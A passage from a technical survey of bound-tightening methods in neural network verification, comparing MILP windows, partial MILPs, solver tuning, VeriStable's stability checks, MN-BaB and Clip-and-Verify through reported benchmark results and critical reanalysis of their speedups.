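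Badilla and colleagues leave tightening time out of the final solving times because its importance depends on how often the bounds are reused. For a single query, counting this time would favour weak bounds further, perhaps even on the deepest networks. The researchers suggest a hybrid with naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers, but they didn't test it.

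### MILPs over a window of layers

Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, made the MILPs smaller by including only a few layers at a time. With a window of two layers, for example, the solver bounds the second layer from the network's input, the third from the first layer's bounds, and the fourth from the second layer's bounds. Each MILP keeps the binary variables of the layers in its window but treats the values entering the window as independent, so the method loses some precision compared with a MILP over all earlier layers.

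The solver stops working on a neuron as soon as a bound fixes its phase. Each MILP has a 30-second limit. If a MILP runs out of time, the solver can still use the best bound it has proved so far, which is valid but may not be the tightest possible.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 85 MNIST queries from the verification competition. The networks had 256 neurons per layer, and the windows covered two to five layers depending on depth. The table compares the bounds from each method before the final search. The last column shows the average lower bound for the property from the LP relaxation of the final MILP. A bound of zero or more would prove the property without branching.

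| Tightening method | Stable neurons | Unstable neurons | Average interval width | LP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 122 | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 |
| CROWN | 454 | 302 | 96.2 | −1,169 |
| α-CROWN | 487 | 269 | 53.5 | −578 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 654 | 102 | 12.9 | −0.64 |
| MILPs over a window | 654 | 102 | 12.4 | −24.8 |

The window method produced slightly narrower intervals than the full MILPs even though it used less information. The 30-second limit probably explains this, since a solver gets closer to the optimum of a smaller problem in the same time. With unlimited time, the full MILPs would be at least as tight. But the LP bound was worse with windows, so the lost dependencies still mattered on some queries.

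α-CROWN approximates the LP bounds, so the drop from 269 unstable neurons to 102 shows roughly what the binary variables add. This is a larger difference than Badilla and colleagues' results would suggest. Their networks all had weight penalties and pruning, which tend to stabilise neurons and so leave less slack for a MILP to remove. The comparison also exaggerates the difference somewhat if α-CROWN's slopes hadn't fully converged.

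The next table gives the results of the final search, with an overall limit of 20 minutes per query and average times in seconds.

| Tightening method | Solved | Timeouts | Tightening | Final MILP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 37 | 48 | 3.5 | 708.6 | 712.1 |
| CROWN | 62 | 23 | 3.5 | 345.9 | 349.4 |
| α-CROWN | 61 | 24 | 4.9 | 340.7 | 345.7 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 79 | 6 | 121.2 | 81.1 | 202.3 |
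| MILPs over a window | 80 | 5 | 90.2 | 64.7 | 154.9 |

The window method spends 86.7 seconds more on tightening than CROWN (90.2 versus 3.5 seconds). To break even, it has to shorten the final MILP, which takes 345.9 seconds with CROWN, by 25%. It shortens the MILP by 281.2 seconds, or 81%, for a net saving of about 195 seconds per query.

These averages don't show the slowdown on easy queries. If they include each timeout as 20 minutes, the solved queries took about 90 seconds each with the window method, 34 with CROWN and 10 with α-CROWN. Zhao and colleagues' plot of solved queries over time also shows the fast methods solving more queries at short time limits, before the MILP-based methods overtake them.

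The paper reports that verification was 1.25 times as fast with windows as with full MILPs, but the totals in its table give 1.31. About two thirds of the time saved came from faster tightening. Most of the rest could come from the one additional query that the window method solved, since a single timeout adds about 14 seconds to the average over 85 queries.

The result also depends on hardware. Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads to tighten a whole layer at once. With eight threads, the same work could take up to 64 times as long, or about 96 minutes per query, when the limit is 20 minutes. The tightening may well have used more processor time than it saved.

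The window method starts from interval arithmetic, which leaves 634 neurons unstable, while CROWN leaves 302. Starting progressive tightening with CROWN could therefore avoid up to half of the MILPs, but fewer if tightening the early layers already improves the interval bounds on later ones. Sosnin and Tsay also suggest computing linear bounds before optimising individual neurons.

The length of the window also affects how many neurons are stabilised. On one difficult query, a two-layer window stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a three-layer window stabilised almost as many as the full MILPs. Zhao and colleagues solved this query within five minutes, which no complete verifier in the competition had done. Without the early stopping rules, tightening those two layers took more than four hours, so they varied the window length only on this query.

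### MILPs with only a few binary variables

Liao and colleagues reduced the solving time in a different way. Their MILPs still cover many layers, but they use binary variables for only a few ReLUs and relax the rest. The solving time then grows exponentially only with the number of binary variables.

The method must select the ReLUs whose relaxations loosen the current bound most. It first solves one LP with every ReLU relaxed. The solution gives the values of the relaxed neurons when the bound is loosest, which the method uses to estimate how much each binary variable could improve the bound. Liao and colleagues prove that this estimate is never too low, so a ReLU with a low estimate can stay relaxed without loosening the bound much. To reach the same accuracy, the method needed about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier rule based on outgoing weights.

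The researchers also compared these partial MILPs with full ones, in which every unstable ReLU has a binary variable. The full MILPs would give tighter bounds given enough time, but the partial ones were more accurate at every practical time limit. This agrees with the window results, where smaller MILPs also produced slightly narrower intervals within 30 seconds.

The complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit and uses partial MILPs only on the images that remain undecided. This keeps the partial MILPs from slowing down easy queries. Liao and colleagues tested it on six networks whose training hadn't made them easy to verify.

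On one of them, an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images it proved robust only from 33% to 40%. A full MILP with a 10,000-second limit also proved 40%. An attack found counterexamples for about 10%, so about half of the images remained undecided.

Across the six networks, Hybrid MILP reduced the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15%, taking 46 to 420 seconds per image on average. These results compare whole verifiers rather than ablate one component, because Hybrid MILP also replaces α,β-CROWN's search on the hard images. Hybrid MILP also gives up completeness, since most ReLUs stay relaxed and some images can remain undecided however long it runs.

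The largest of these networks has about 17,000 ReLUs. An earlier variant of α,β-CROWN computed full MILP bounds for part of the network before its search, but according to Liao and colleagues this works only up to about 2,000 ReLUs.

### The effect of the MILP solver's settings

The time that tightening saves also depends on the MILP solver's speed. König (2025), in *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, tuned 62 Gurobi settings inside MIPVerify and Venus but did not tune the tightening method, so the experiment shows how much the search can change while the verifiers' own procedures stay the same.

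No single configuration worked well on every query. One sped up a query 500-fold but timed out on another that Gurobi's defaults could solve. König therefore ran two to four configurations in parallel and stopped when one finished. The default and tuned versions had the same total budget of processor time.

The table gives the share of queries that timed out and a penalised average of processor time, which counts each timeout as ten times the time limit. The average covers only queries that at least one compared version solved.

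| Verifier | Network | Timeouts, default → tuned | Penalised average, default → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | MNIST, 500 ReLUs | 17.7% → 15.0% | 22,065 → 8,478 s |
| MIPVerify | Second MNIST classifier | 1.6% → 1.4% | 2,969 → 1,844 s |
| Venus | MNIST, 500 ReLUs | 9.8% → 6.1% | 6,534 → 636 s |
| Venus | Second MNIST classifier | 1.6% → 0.6% | 1,975 → 272 s |
| Venus | ACAS Xu | 1.8% → 1.2% | 1,314 → 443 s |

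In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, MIPVerify was slowest on the 500-ReLU network. The penalty makes the improvements look larger than the speed-up on a typical query. In the first row, about three quarters of the default version's average comes from queries that only that version failed to solve.

König left MIPVerify out of the ACAS Xu test because, with default settings, MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of the queries, even with over ten hours of processor time per query. ACAS Xu properties often cover large input ranges, over which interval and LP bounds are probably too loose to stabilise many neurons. Venus can split the input range and tighten the bounds again on each part, which may explain why it solved nearly all of the same benchmark.

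Tightening saves less time when the solver is faster. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the window method added 87 seconds of tightening and saved 281 seconds in the final MILP. If better settings made every final MILP 3.2 times as fast, the saving would only offset the added tightening time. But the tightening problems are also MILPs, so better settings could speed them up too. König left the verifiers' own settings to future work, and tuning them together with Gurobi's would show which effect is larger.

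## Neuron stability checks in VeriStable's DPLL(T) search

MIPVerify and similar verifiers optimise each neuron's bounds once, before the search. VeriStable, a verifier from George Mason University and the University of Virginia, checks during the search which neurons have become stable under the phases chosen so far. It solves the same kind of optimisation problem, but for at most 64 neurons at a time.

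### How DPLL(T) verifies a network

DPLL (Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland) is the classic search algorithm behind modern SAT solvers. DPLL(T) adds a theory solver, which checks the Boolean choices against facts that the Boolean formula leaves out, such as a network's weights. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduced NeuralSAT, which applies this scheme to neural networks. Each ReLU gets a variable that is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. The solver then repeats these steps:

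1. The Boolean search chooses an undecided ReLU and a phase for it.
2. It applies the clauses learned so far. For example, if a clause requires at least one of two ReLUs to be active and one of them is inactive, the other must be active.
3. The theory solver computes bounds under the current phases and checks whether an unsafe output is still possible.
4. If it isn't, the solver works out which choices caused the conflict, learns a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks.

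VeriStable's DPLL(T) search amounts to branch and bound with conflict clauses, much like Marabou with PICID. VeriStable computes its bounds with the same library that α,β-CROWN uses.

Duong, Xu, Nguyen and Dwyer built VeriStable by adding three features to NeuralSAT, which they describe in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*:

- Stability checks test whether undecided neurons have only one possible phase under the current choices.
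- Parallel search processes up to 4,000 nodes at once. It explores both phases of each split, so it doesn't need to backtrack.
- Restarts abandon a search tree that has grown too large and begin again with a different order of splits. The solver keeps the learned clauses, which hold for the whole query.

### Which neurons the solver checks, and when

A stability check comes after the clauses have been applied and before the theory solver looks for a conflict. It has four steps:

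1. The solver builds a MILP of the network in which the phases chosen so far are fixed.
2. It ranks the undecided neurons by how close their lower or upper bound is to zero, and selects the first 64.
3. For each of them, Gurobi optimises the bound closer to zero. If a neuron's input lies in [−0.1, 3], for example, this is the lower bound.
4. If the neuron is still unstable, Gurobi optimises the other bound.

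One check therefore involves at most 128 optimisation problems, which the solver runs in parallel. Each phase the search has already fixed removes a binary variable, so these problems are easier than the ones MIPVerify solves at the root. If Gurobi fails to solve one, the search continues.

The paper leaves two details of the MILP unclear. Its formulas include binary variables, but its worked example describes the step as LP solving, which would give looser bounds. The procedure also takes the output property as input, but the listed constraints don't use it. If the solver does add the negated property, it could also fix neurons that are stable only when the output is unsafe, as forward-backward analysis does.

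It's also unclear how often the checks run. The algorithm runs one only under a condition that the paper doesn't define. Checking all 4,000 parallel nodes could require solving 512,000 optimisation problems, so the solver presumably skips most of them. A plot of the checks' success over time extends to only about 14 calls.

The worked example has four hidden ReLUs and two outputs, and the property to prove is that y0 always exceeds y1. The solver tracks a margin, the lower bound of y0 minus the upper bound of y1, and a positive margin proves the property. At the root, the margin is −0.1663. The stability check then raises the fourth neuron's lower bound from −0.16 to 0, which makes that neuron active, and narrows the third neuron's interval from [−0.42, 0.16] to [−0.3, 0.09]. The margin improves to −0.0942, and three neurons remain undecided.

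Next, the solver splits on the second neuron. The inactive case has a margin of 0.0001, so the solver closes it and learns that this neuron must be active. The active case has a margin of −0.0941 and needs further splits. Checks at these two nodes stabilise no more neurons. The first check may still have saved more than one split, because the inactive case closed by so small a margin that looser bounds might have left it open.

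### The ablation on difficult MNIST queries

Duong, Xu and colleagues tested the three features on fully connected MNIST classifiers. They varied the depth and width of a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons to generate 38 variants, then combined these with 16 robustness properties to get 608 queries. They removed every query that α,β-CROWN or another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds, which left 90. The ablation uses the 51 of these that at least one verifier solved, all of them UNSAT, and leaves out the 39 that none solved.

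The time limit was 900 seconds. The published averages include timeouts at the full limit, and the last column removes them.

| Configuration | Solved (of 51) | Average with timeouts (s) | Average on solved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 | 484 |
| Stability checks | 6 | 833 | 333 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 | 220 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 | 423 |
| Parallel search and stability checks | 38 | 431 | 270 |
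| All three | 48 | 330 | 295 |

On their own, the stability checks increased the number of solved queries only from four to six. They probably also made the solver faster on the original four. The six solved queries took about 2,000 seconds in total, and each took more than 200. If the original four are among these six, they took at most about 1,600 seconds together, compared with 1,935 before.

The checks helped far more with parallel search, where they raised the number of solved queries from 14 to 38. When restarts were also enabled, they raised it from 17 to 48. Duong, Xu and colleagues explain that stabilised neurons narrow the search tree, so 4,000 parallel nodes cover a larger share of it.

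The time limit may also contribute to this difference. If the checks cut every search tree to a tenth of its size, they would let the solver finish an additional query only if the original tree was between one and ten times as large as the solver can search in 900 seconds. Without parallel search, most of these trees may have been far too large for a tenfold reduction to help. The increase from 14 to 38 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the checks removed a larger share of nodes than in the sequential solver.

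Restarts had a less consistent effect. Without stability checks, they let the solver finish three more queries but raised the average time from 713 to 741 seconds. Restarts must have slowed other queries, because a timeout counts as 900 seconds and solving a query that had timed out can only lower this average. If the solver still finished the original 14 queries, their total time rose by at least 46%. The paper instead attributes the higher average to the three new queries, whose times include the time spent before the restart.

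The paper plots the share of neurons that each check stabilised and the share of running time the checks took, but its text gives no numbers for either. It describes the average number of stabilised neurons as low, with high variance, and the time spent on checks as considerable. It does not report the number of search nodes, so the solved queries and running times are the only evidence that the search trees became smaller.

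### Results on convolutional and residual networks

The ablation covers only fully connected networks. For other types, the paper compares whole tools, so the difference between NeuralSAT and VeriStable reflects all three features together. The table gives the number of queries solved, excluding those that no verifier could solve. ResNets (residual networks) have extra connections that skip some layers.

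| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Queries | NeuralSAT | VeriStable | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 300 | 186 | 184 | 186 | 185 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 500–1,500 | 79 | 59 | 78 | 78 |
| MNIST, the ablation's queries | 700–5,100 | 51 | 4 | 48 | 40 |
| CIFAR, convolutional | 17,000–62,000 | 192 | 190 | 192 | 190 |
| CIFAR, ResNets | 11,000 | 72 | 69 | 72 | 72 |

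VeriStable solved 70 more queries than NeuralSAT, 63 of them on the two sets of fully connected MNIST networks. On the other three benchmarks, NeuralSAT already solved at least 96% of the queries, so stability checks could add very little. They may have slowed the solver there, but the paper gives no running times for these benchmarks.

VeriStable's lead over α,β-CROWN on the ablation's queries comes partly from how the researchers chose those queries. They removed the ones that α,β-CROWN could solve quickly, but not the ones that VeriStable could. They also ran α,β-CROWN with settings designed for the other MNIST benchmark, because the default settings performed poorly.

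### When a check is likely to save time

A stability check can help only if some undecided neurons actually have a fixed phase. If fast bounds have already stabilised nearly every neuron, few such neurons remain. If thousands are unstable, checking 64 of them may make little difference, and each MILP has more binary variables. On the ablation's networks, 64 neurons are between 1% and 9% of the hidden neurons, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% on the convolutional CIFAR networks. The checks are therefore likely to work best on moderately sized networks with many neurons whose bounds barely cross zero. The paper doesn't report how many neurons were unstable at the start of each query, so its results can't confirm this.

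*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* introduced ReluSplitter, a tool that destabilises neurons and could be used to vary the number of unstable neurons under controlled conditions. Running VeriStable with and without stability checks on the original and modified networks would show how the benefit of the checks depends on that number.

The length of the search also matters, because checks are more useful near the root. Fixing a neuron's phase at the root removes that split from the whole tree, while fixing it ten splits down removes it from only one of up to 1,024 subtrees. The checks also stabilised more neurons early in the search than later, which Duong, Xu and colleagues attribute to testing the neurons closest to zero first.

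Like slow passes at the root, the checks may slow down easy queries. The ablation excluded most of these queries, so it provides little evidence about this effect.

### Later results from NeuralSAT

The developers have since merged VeriStable's features into NeuralSAT. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), they attribute a significant improvement to the three features combined. The project's *NeuralSAT* page lists second-place finishes in 2024 and 2025, and Ladner and colleagues report a fourth-place finish in 2026. These rankings don't isolate the effect of the stability checks.

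*NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) compares the tool's 2025 and 2024 versions on the competition's benchmarks. Both versions use stability checks. The 2025 version proved 1,296 properties, up from 1,201, and found 981 counterexamples, up from 973.

Part of the newer version's gain came on the SafeNLP text classifiers, where the number of proved properties rose from 378 to 411. Duong and colleagues attribute this improvement to trying to solve queries on small fully connected networks directly as a MILP before starting the DPLL(T) search. For these queries, giving Gurobi the whole problem evidently worked better than using it to check individual neurons during the search.

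The newer version also splits the input range instead of neurons when a network has few inputs. The phases of individual neurons should therefore matter less on ACAS Xu, where both versions solved all 186 queries.

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer recorded the search trees for UNSAT queries on eight fully connected and eight convolutional networks. NeuralSAT with stability checks produced trees with 95 leaves on average, compared with 230 for α,β-CROWN. However, its leaves contained more unstable neurons, averaging 601 compared with 414. The two verifiers differ in many other ways, and the study gives no tree sizes for NeuralSAT without the checks.

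The same study includes a cleaner ablation, though it tests a proof checker rather than a verifier. The checker uses a MILP for each leaf of a finished search tree to confirm that the leaf excludes unsafe outputs. Before it starts, it can run a stability analysis of the whole network and replace stable ReLUs with linear equations. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that this analysis alone increased the number of solved problems by 36%. Skipping leaves whose parent already excludes unsafe outputs increased it by 5%, and combining the two optimisations increased it by 46%.

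With both optimisations, the most common number of unstable neurons per MILP fell from about 400 to 100. The checker runs its stability analysis once and uses the result for every leaf, so the analysis makes up for its running time more easily than a check inside VeriStable's search does.

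## Tighter bounds at every node of a branch-and-bound search

The proof checker in the previous section computes its bounds once and reuses them at every leaf. Many GPU verifiers do the same during the search, bounding hidden neurons at the root and keeping those intervals throughout. The intervals stay valid after a split, but they may be much wider than a neuron's remaining range. Whether recomputing them saves time depends on how much time the verifier already spends on each node.

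### What a node costs on a GPU

Shmuel and Katz describe tightening bounds after each split as a way to limit the growth of the search tree, and Marabou does this. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* why GPU verifiers usually don't. A verifier needs bounds on only a few outputs to close a node, while hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, they estimate that a full update of the bounds can take 10 seconds per node.

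*Fast and Complete* (2020) describes earlier verifiers as typically solving an LP at each node, and replaces the LP with fast incomplete methods that can process many nodes in parallel. Suppose a GPU takes 50 ms to process a batch of either 10 or 1,000 nodes. The time per node is then 5 ms in the small batch and 0.05 ms in the large one, but removing nodes from a half-empty batch saves almost no time because the batch still takes about 50 ms.

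With full batches, the average time per node can be very short. On one ACAS Xu query in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN processed 5.5 million nodes in 19.2 seconds, or about 3.5 microseconds per node. Marabou needed about 82 ms per state on the same family of networks, though the trees aren't directly comparable because α,β-CROWN split the input range on this query instead of the ReLUs. Under the break-even condition, a procedure that adds 3.5 microseconds per node to α,β-CROWN's search has to more than halve the tree to save time.

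Tightening can also increase the time spent per node by using more memory, since fewer nodes fit in a batch when the subproblems are larger. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) used batches of 100 to 400 nodes on an MNIST network with 3,604 activations, but only 2 to 20 on a network with 34,688.

### The early evidence for recomputing bounds

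Bunel and colleagues argued for per-node tightening before GPU verifiers were common. They repeatedly shrank a network's input region and compared two lower bounds on the network's output, one from a relaxation rebuilt for each region and one from the original relaxation with only the input bounds updated. The rebuilt relaxation gave tighter bounds, and the difference was larger on a deep ACAS Xu network than on a shallow one that predicts vehicle collisions.

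The solver reluBaB uses LPs to recompute every hidden neuron's bounds after each split, whereas Planet keeps a single relaxation. On 188 ACAS Xu queries, reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet. On 500 collision-detection queries, however, it was much slower than the other solvers, most of which finished everything in about 10 seconds.

Bunel and colleagues attribute the ACAS Xu result to the recomputed bounds, since reluBaB and Planet both split on ReLUs and use the same type of relaxation. However, reluBaB used the commercial LP solver Gurobi, while Planet used the open-source GLPK, which may be slower. Unlike reluBaB, Planet also learns from conflicts. The two may also have split ReLUs in a different order, because reluBaB always takes the first undecided ReLU in the earliest layer that has one.

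The paper's main result is even harder to attribute to tightening. Its best solver, BaBSB, solved 98.4% of the ACAS Xu queries within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two. BaBSB recomputes all bounds with LPs, but it also splits the input range and chooses each split by estimating how much it would improve the output bound. A simpler version, BaB, uses the same bounds but always splits the widest input. The difference between the two, which comes entirely from branching, accounts for a significant part of the gain. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) likewise argues that how well branch and bound scales depends on how the solver chooses its splits.

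On a subset of 20 ACAS Xu properties, reluBaB took 1.69 seconds per node and Reluplex took 0.30. At those speeds, reluBaB would finish sooner only if it visited fewer than 18% as many nodes as Reluplex. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, a single LP took more than 2 seconds, so tightening 100 neurons with 200 such LPs would take over six minutes per node. For networks like this, Bunel and colleagues computed hidden bounds with faster, looser methods and solved only one LP per node, for the output. They often found this worthwhile even though it required many more splits.

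### Joint constraints throughout the search: MN-BaB

Ferrari and colleagues instead did more computation at each node. Their verifier, MN-BaB, adds PRIMA's joint constraints on groups of neurons to the bounds at every node, whereas PMNR uses joint bounds only at the root. Like INVPROP, MN-BaB gives each constraint a non-negative multiplier and searches for good multiplier values on a GPU, without an LP solver.

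After a split, MN-BaB recomputes bounds only for the layers after the split neuron. If the split is in layer k of a network with L layers, the computation is roughly

2·dₖ₊₁·Cₖ₊₁ + … + 2·d_L·C_L

where dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i and Cᵢ is the cost of one back-substitution from that layer. The factor of 2 covers the lower and upper bounds. Splits in late layers are therefore cheaper, and an optional *cost-adjusted* rule divides each neuron's branching score by this cost.

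The ablation uses two residual CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and 10,340 activations. Stronger regularisation in training makes ResNet6-B easier to verify. The table shows the effect of the joint constraints on the first 100 test images, with a 600-second limit.

| Network | Branching | Images verified, without → with | Average time, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | None | 30 → 39 | 0.4 → 13.2 s |
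| | BaBSR | 42 → 47 | 247 → 213 s |
| | Cost-adjusted BaBSR | 46 → 48 | 219 → 203 s |
| ResNet6-B | None | 58 → 61 | 0.7 → 4.1 s |
| | BaBSR | 61 → 63 | 78 → 66 s |
| | Cost-adjusted BaBSR | 63 → 65 | 65 → 51 s |

On both networks, the search needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer nodes to reach the same lower bound with the constraints than without them. This measure can include queries that timed out. Ferrari and colleagues give only ratios, not node counts.

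In the rows without branching, the constraints made a single bound computation about 33 times as slow on ResNet6-A and 6 times as slow on ResNet6-B. If every node slowed down by roughly the same factor, the tree would have to shrink to about 3% of its size on the first network and 17% on the second to keep the total running time the same. The reported trees shrank to 1% of their size or less, well below both thresholds.

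Yet with BaBSR, the average time fell by only 14% on ResNet6-A and 16% on ResNet6-B. Much of this is due to timeouts. Without the constraints, 33 images on ResNet6-A remained undecided, and at 600 seconds each they would make up about 80% of the average. Solving five of them could account for most of the 34-second drop, so the averages are a poor measure of the speedup on other images.

The paper also reports that the constraints let MN-BaB verify 20% more images on ResNet6-A in 22% less time. Those figures match the increase from 46 to 55 images, but that comparison also replaces BaBSR with a branching rule designed for the joint constraints. With branching held fixed, the gain was at most 12%. Adjusting BaBSR to account for computation, without joint constraints, raised the count from 42 to 46, almost as much as the constraints did.

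Ferrari and colleagues found that the constraints and the new branching rule made little difference on easy queries. On ResNet6-B, using the constraints without any search verified as many images as searching with BaBSR without the constraints, in about a twentieth of the average time. ERAN, an older tool that combines PRIMA with a partial MILP, also performed better than MN-BaB on some of the easier networks. On the MNIST network with 34,688 activations, ERAN verified 78.6% of the images in 6 seconds on average, while MN-BaB verified 78.3% in 21 seconds.

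### One clipping step

Clip-and-Verify, which is part of α,β-CROWN, tightens the bounds on hidden neurons without repeating the back-substitution. It keeps the linear expressions from an earlier pass and evaluates them over a smaller set of inputs. On the network where a full update took 10 seconds per node, this took 0.3 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a network whose inputs are x1 in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1]. It computes:

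- v1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6
- v2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7
- y = ReLU(v1) − ReLU(v2)

An output is unsafe if y is negative. At the root, v1 lies in [−2, 22] and v2 in [−13, 5], so both ReLUs are unstable. A counterexample exists at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, where y is −1 and the first ReLU is active. In the other branch, v1 ≤ 0 and y is −ReLU(v2).

If the solver keeps the root interval for v2, the triangle's upper line gives ReLU(v2) ≤ 5(v2 + 13)/18. When v1 ≤ 0, v2 is at most −3, but the line still allows ReLU(v2) to reach 2.78. The lower bound on y is therefore −2.78, and the node stays open even though the solver used the split when bounding the output.

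*Relaxed clipping* uses the split to shrink the input region. Since x1 − 7·x2 + 6 ≤ 0:

- x1 is at least −1, so x2 must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71.
- x2 is at most 1, so x1 must be at most 1.

Over the smaller region, v2 is at most 5 − 0.71 − 7 = −2.71, so the second ReLU is inactive, y is 0, and the node closes. In the paper's version, the bound on y is still −2, because its relaxation of the first ReLU doesn't use the phase that the split fixed.

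*Complete clipping* applies the constraint directly to each neuron's bound. Because v1 is at most 0, v2 can't exceed v2 − 5·v1, which equals 34·x2 − 37 and is at most −3. That bound is the exact maximum and slightly tighter than −2.71. With one constraint, the solver finds the best multiplier, here 5, by sorting the multiplier values at which an input's coefficient becomes zero. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time, which is fast but not always exact.

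In a test on one ACAS Xu query, a round of complete clipping took 2.8 ms on the GPU. Gurobi, limited to 10 simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy. The experiment involved 30 million LPs, and solving them one at a time at 2.47 seconds each would take more than two years, so each round must have covered many LPs.

The same method works when the solver splits the input range. If the lower bound on a safety margin is 2x − 1 for x in [0, 1], every x above 0.5 is safe, and the search only needs to cover [0, 0.5]. This reuses an expression the solver has already computed to bound the output.

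### Clipping on and off

The first experiment uses input splitting on the competition benchmarks ACAS Xu, NN4Sys and lsnc, which contains neural controllers. "Reordered" means the solver clips each child after a split instead of clipping the parent before the split. The table gives total nodes and total time.

| Clipping | lsnc | ACAS Xu | NN4Sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142.3 million, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
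| Relaxed | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s |
| Relaxed, reordered | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Every configuration solved 40 queries on lsnc and 194 on NN4Sys. On ACAS Xu, clipping raised the number from 138 to 139.

Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks. Switching from reordered relaxed clipping to complete clipping saved more time only on lsnc, where the time per node rose about 11-fold but the number of nodes fell 12-fold, reducing the total time by 14%. On ACAS Xu, the time per node rose 1.9-fold and the number of nodes fell only 1.7-fold, which made the solver 12% slower. On NN4Sys, complete clipping removed just 7% of the nodes and more than doubled the running time.

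The large improvement over the ACAS Xu baseline comes mostly from one query. The paper's results for individual queries suggest that the baseline's 281 seconds include a 120-second timeout on a query that clipping solved in 7 to 9 seconds. Without that query, the total was about 161 seconds with no clipping, 142 with relaxed clipping and 162 with complete clipping. On the remaining queries, complete clipping removed about 86% of the nodes but saved no time. Most of these queries took about a second in every configuration, so fixed overhead such as starting the solver probably took up most of that time.

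Complete clipping was far more useful on two hard queries about controllers for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Unmodified α,β-CROWN failed to solve either within three days. On the first, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22 hours, with 58% fewer nodes. Only complete clipping solved the second, in 29 hours.

Zhou and colleagues also tested clipping with ReLU splits. The baseline was β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that applies split constraints while keeping the root bounds for hidden neurons. They applied complete clipping to selected neurons and kept the baseline's branching rule and time limits. The table gives averages over verified queries.

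| Network | Verified | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% → 45.5% | 12,621 → 1,037 | 5.3 → 1.4 s |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% → 51.0% | 482 → 150 | 1.05 → 0.84 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 83.3% → 86.1% | 2,106 → 478 | 9.2 → 6.1 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% → 63.0% | 1,536 → 153 | 8.2 → 6.6 s |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% → 70.0% | 831 → 188 | 8.7 → 9.5 s |
| Vision transformer | 59.0% → 61.0% | 150 → 85 | 22.0 → 10.8 s |

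The first two rows are the easiest to interpret because the share of queries verified didn't change. On CNN-A-Adv, clipping cut nodes by 92% and time by 74%. On CNN-A-Mix-4, which started with a much smaller tree, it cut nodes by 69% but time by only 20%. Small trees leave less search time to save, and they may not fill the GPU's batches. On TinyImageNet, the solver verified five more queries, which could account for the higher average time if they took about 32 seconds each.

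### How many neurons to tighten

Varying the number of neurons that receive complete clipping directly tests the break-even condition. Zhou and colleagues did this on CNN-A-Mix, using BaBSR's score to select neurons in each layer.

| Neurons clipped per layer | Queries verified | Average nodes | Average time | Time per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s | 0.7 ms |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s | 1.0 ms |
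| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s | 1.1 ms |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s | 4.4 ms |

Clipping all neurons instead of 20 removed 58% of the nodes but nearly doubled the time, and one query timed out. Each node took 4.6 times as long, so clipping all neurons would have had to remove 78% of the nodes to keep the total time the same. The paper's text reports a time saving of up to 19% from clipping 20 or 50 neurons, but the averages in its table show no saving, and the benefit was the two additional queries.

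CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet followed the same pattern. On both, clipping all neurons instead of 20 per layer removed 19% of the nodes but increased the time by 50%. With 20 neurons per layer, choosing them by BaBSR's score instead of at random reduced the number of nodes by about 10% and the time by 16% to 17%.

On lsnc, by contrast, clipping five sixths of the neurons cut the number of nodes by 90% and the time from 13.4 to 8.7 seconds. Clipping all of them cut the time further, to 7.7 seconds. The search trees for this benchmark contained up to 18 million nodes, so there was much more search time to save.

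Relaxed clipping takes so little compute that Zhou and colleagues recommend always using it, although it can become less effective with many inputs. With thousands of pixels, the box hardly shrinks, because changes in the other pixels can offset a change in any one of them. Complete clipping avoids this problem, but its memory use grows with the product of batch size, layer width and number of constraints.

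### Cuts restrict combinations of neurons

A neuron bound limits one neuron's value, while a *cut* (short for cutting plane) is an inequality that can involve several neurons. A cut may exclude combinations of values without narrowing any single neuron's interval.

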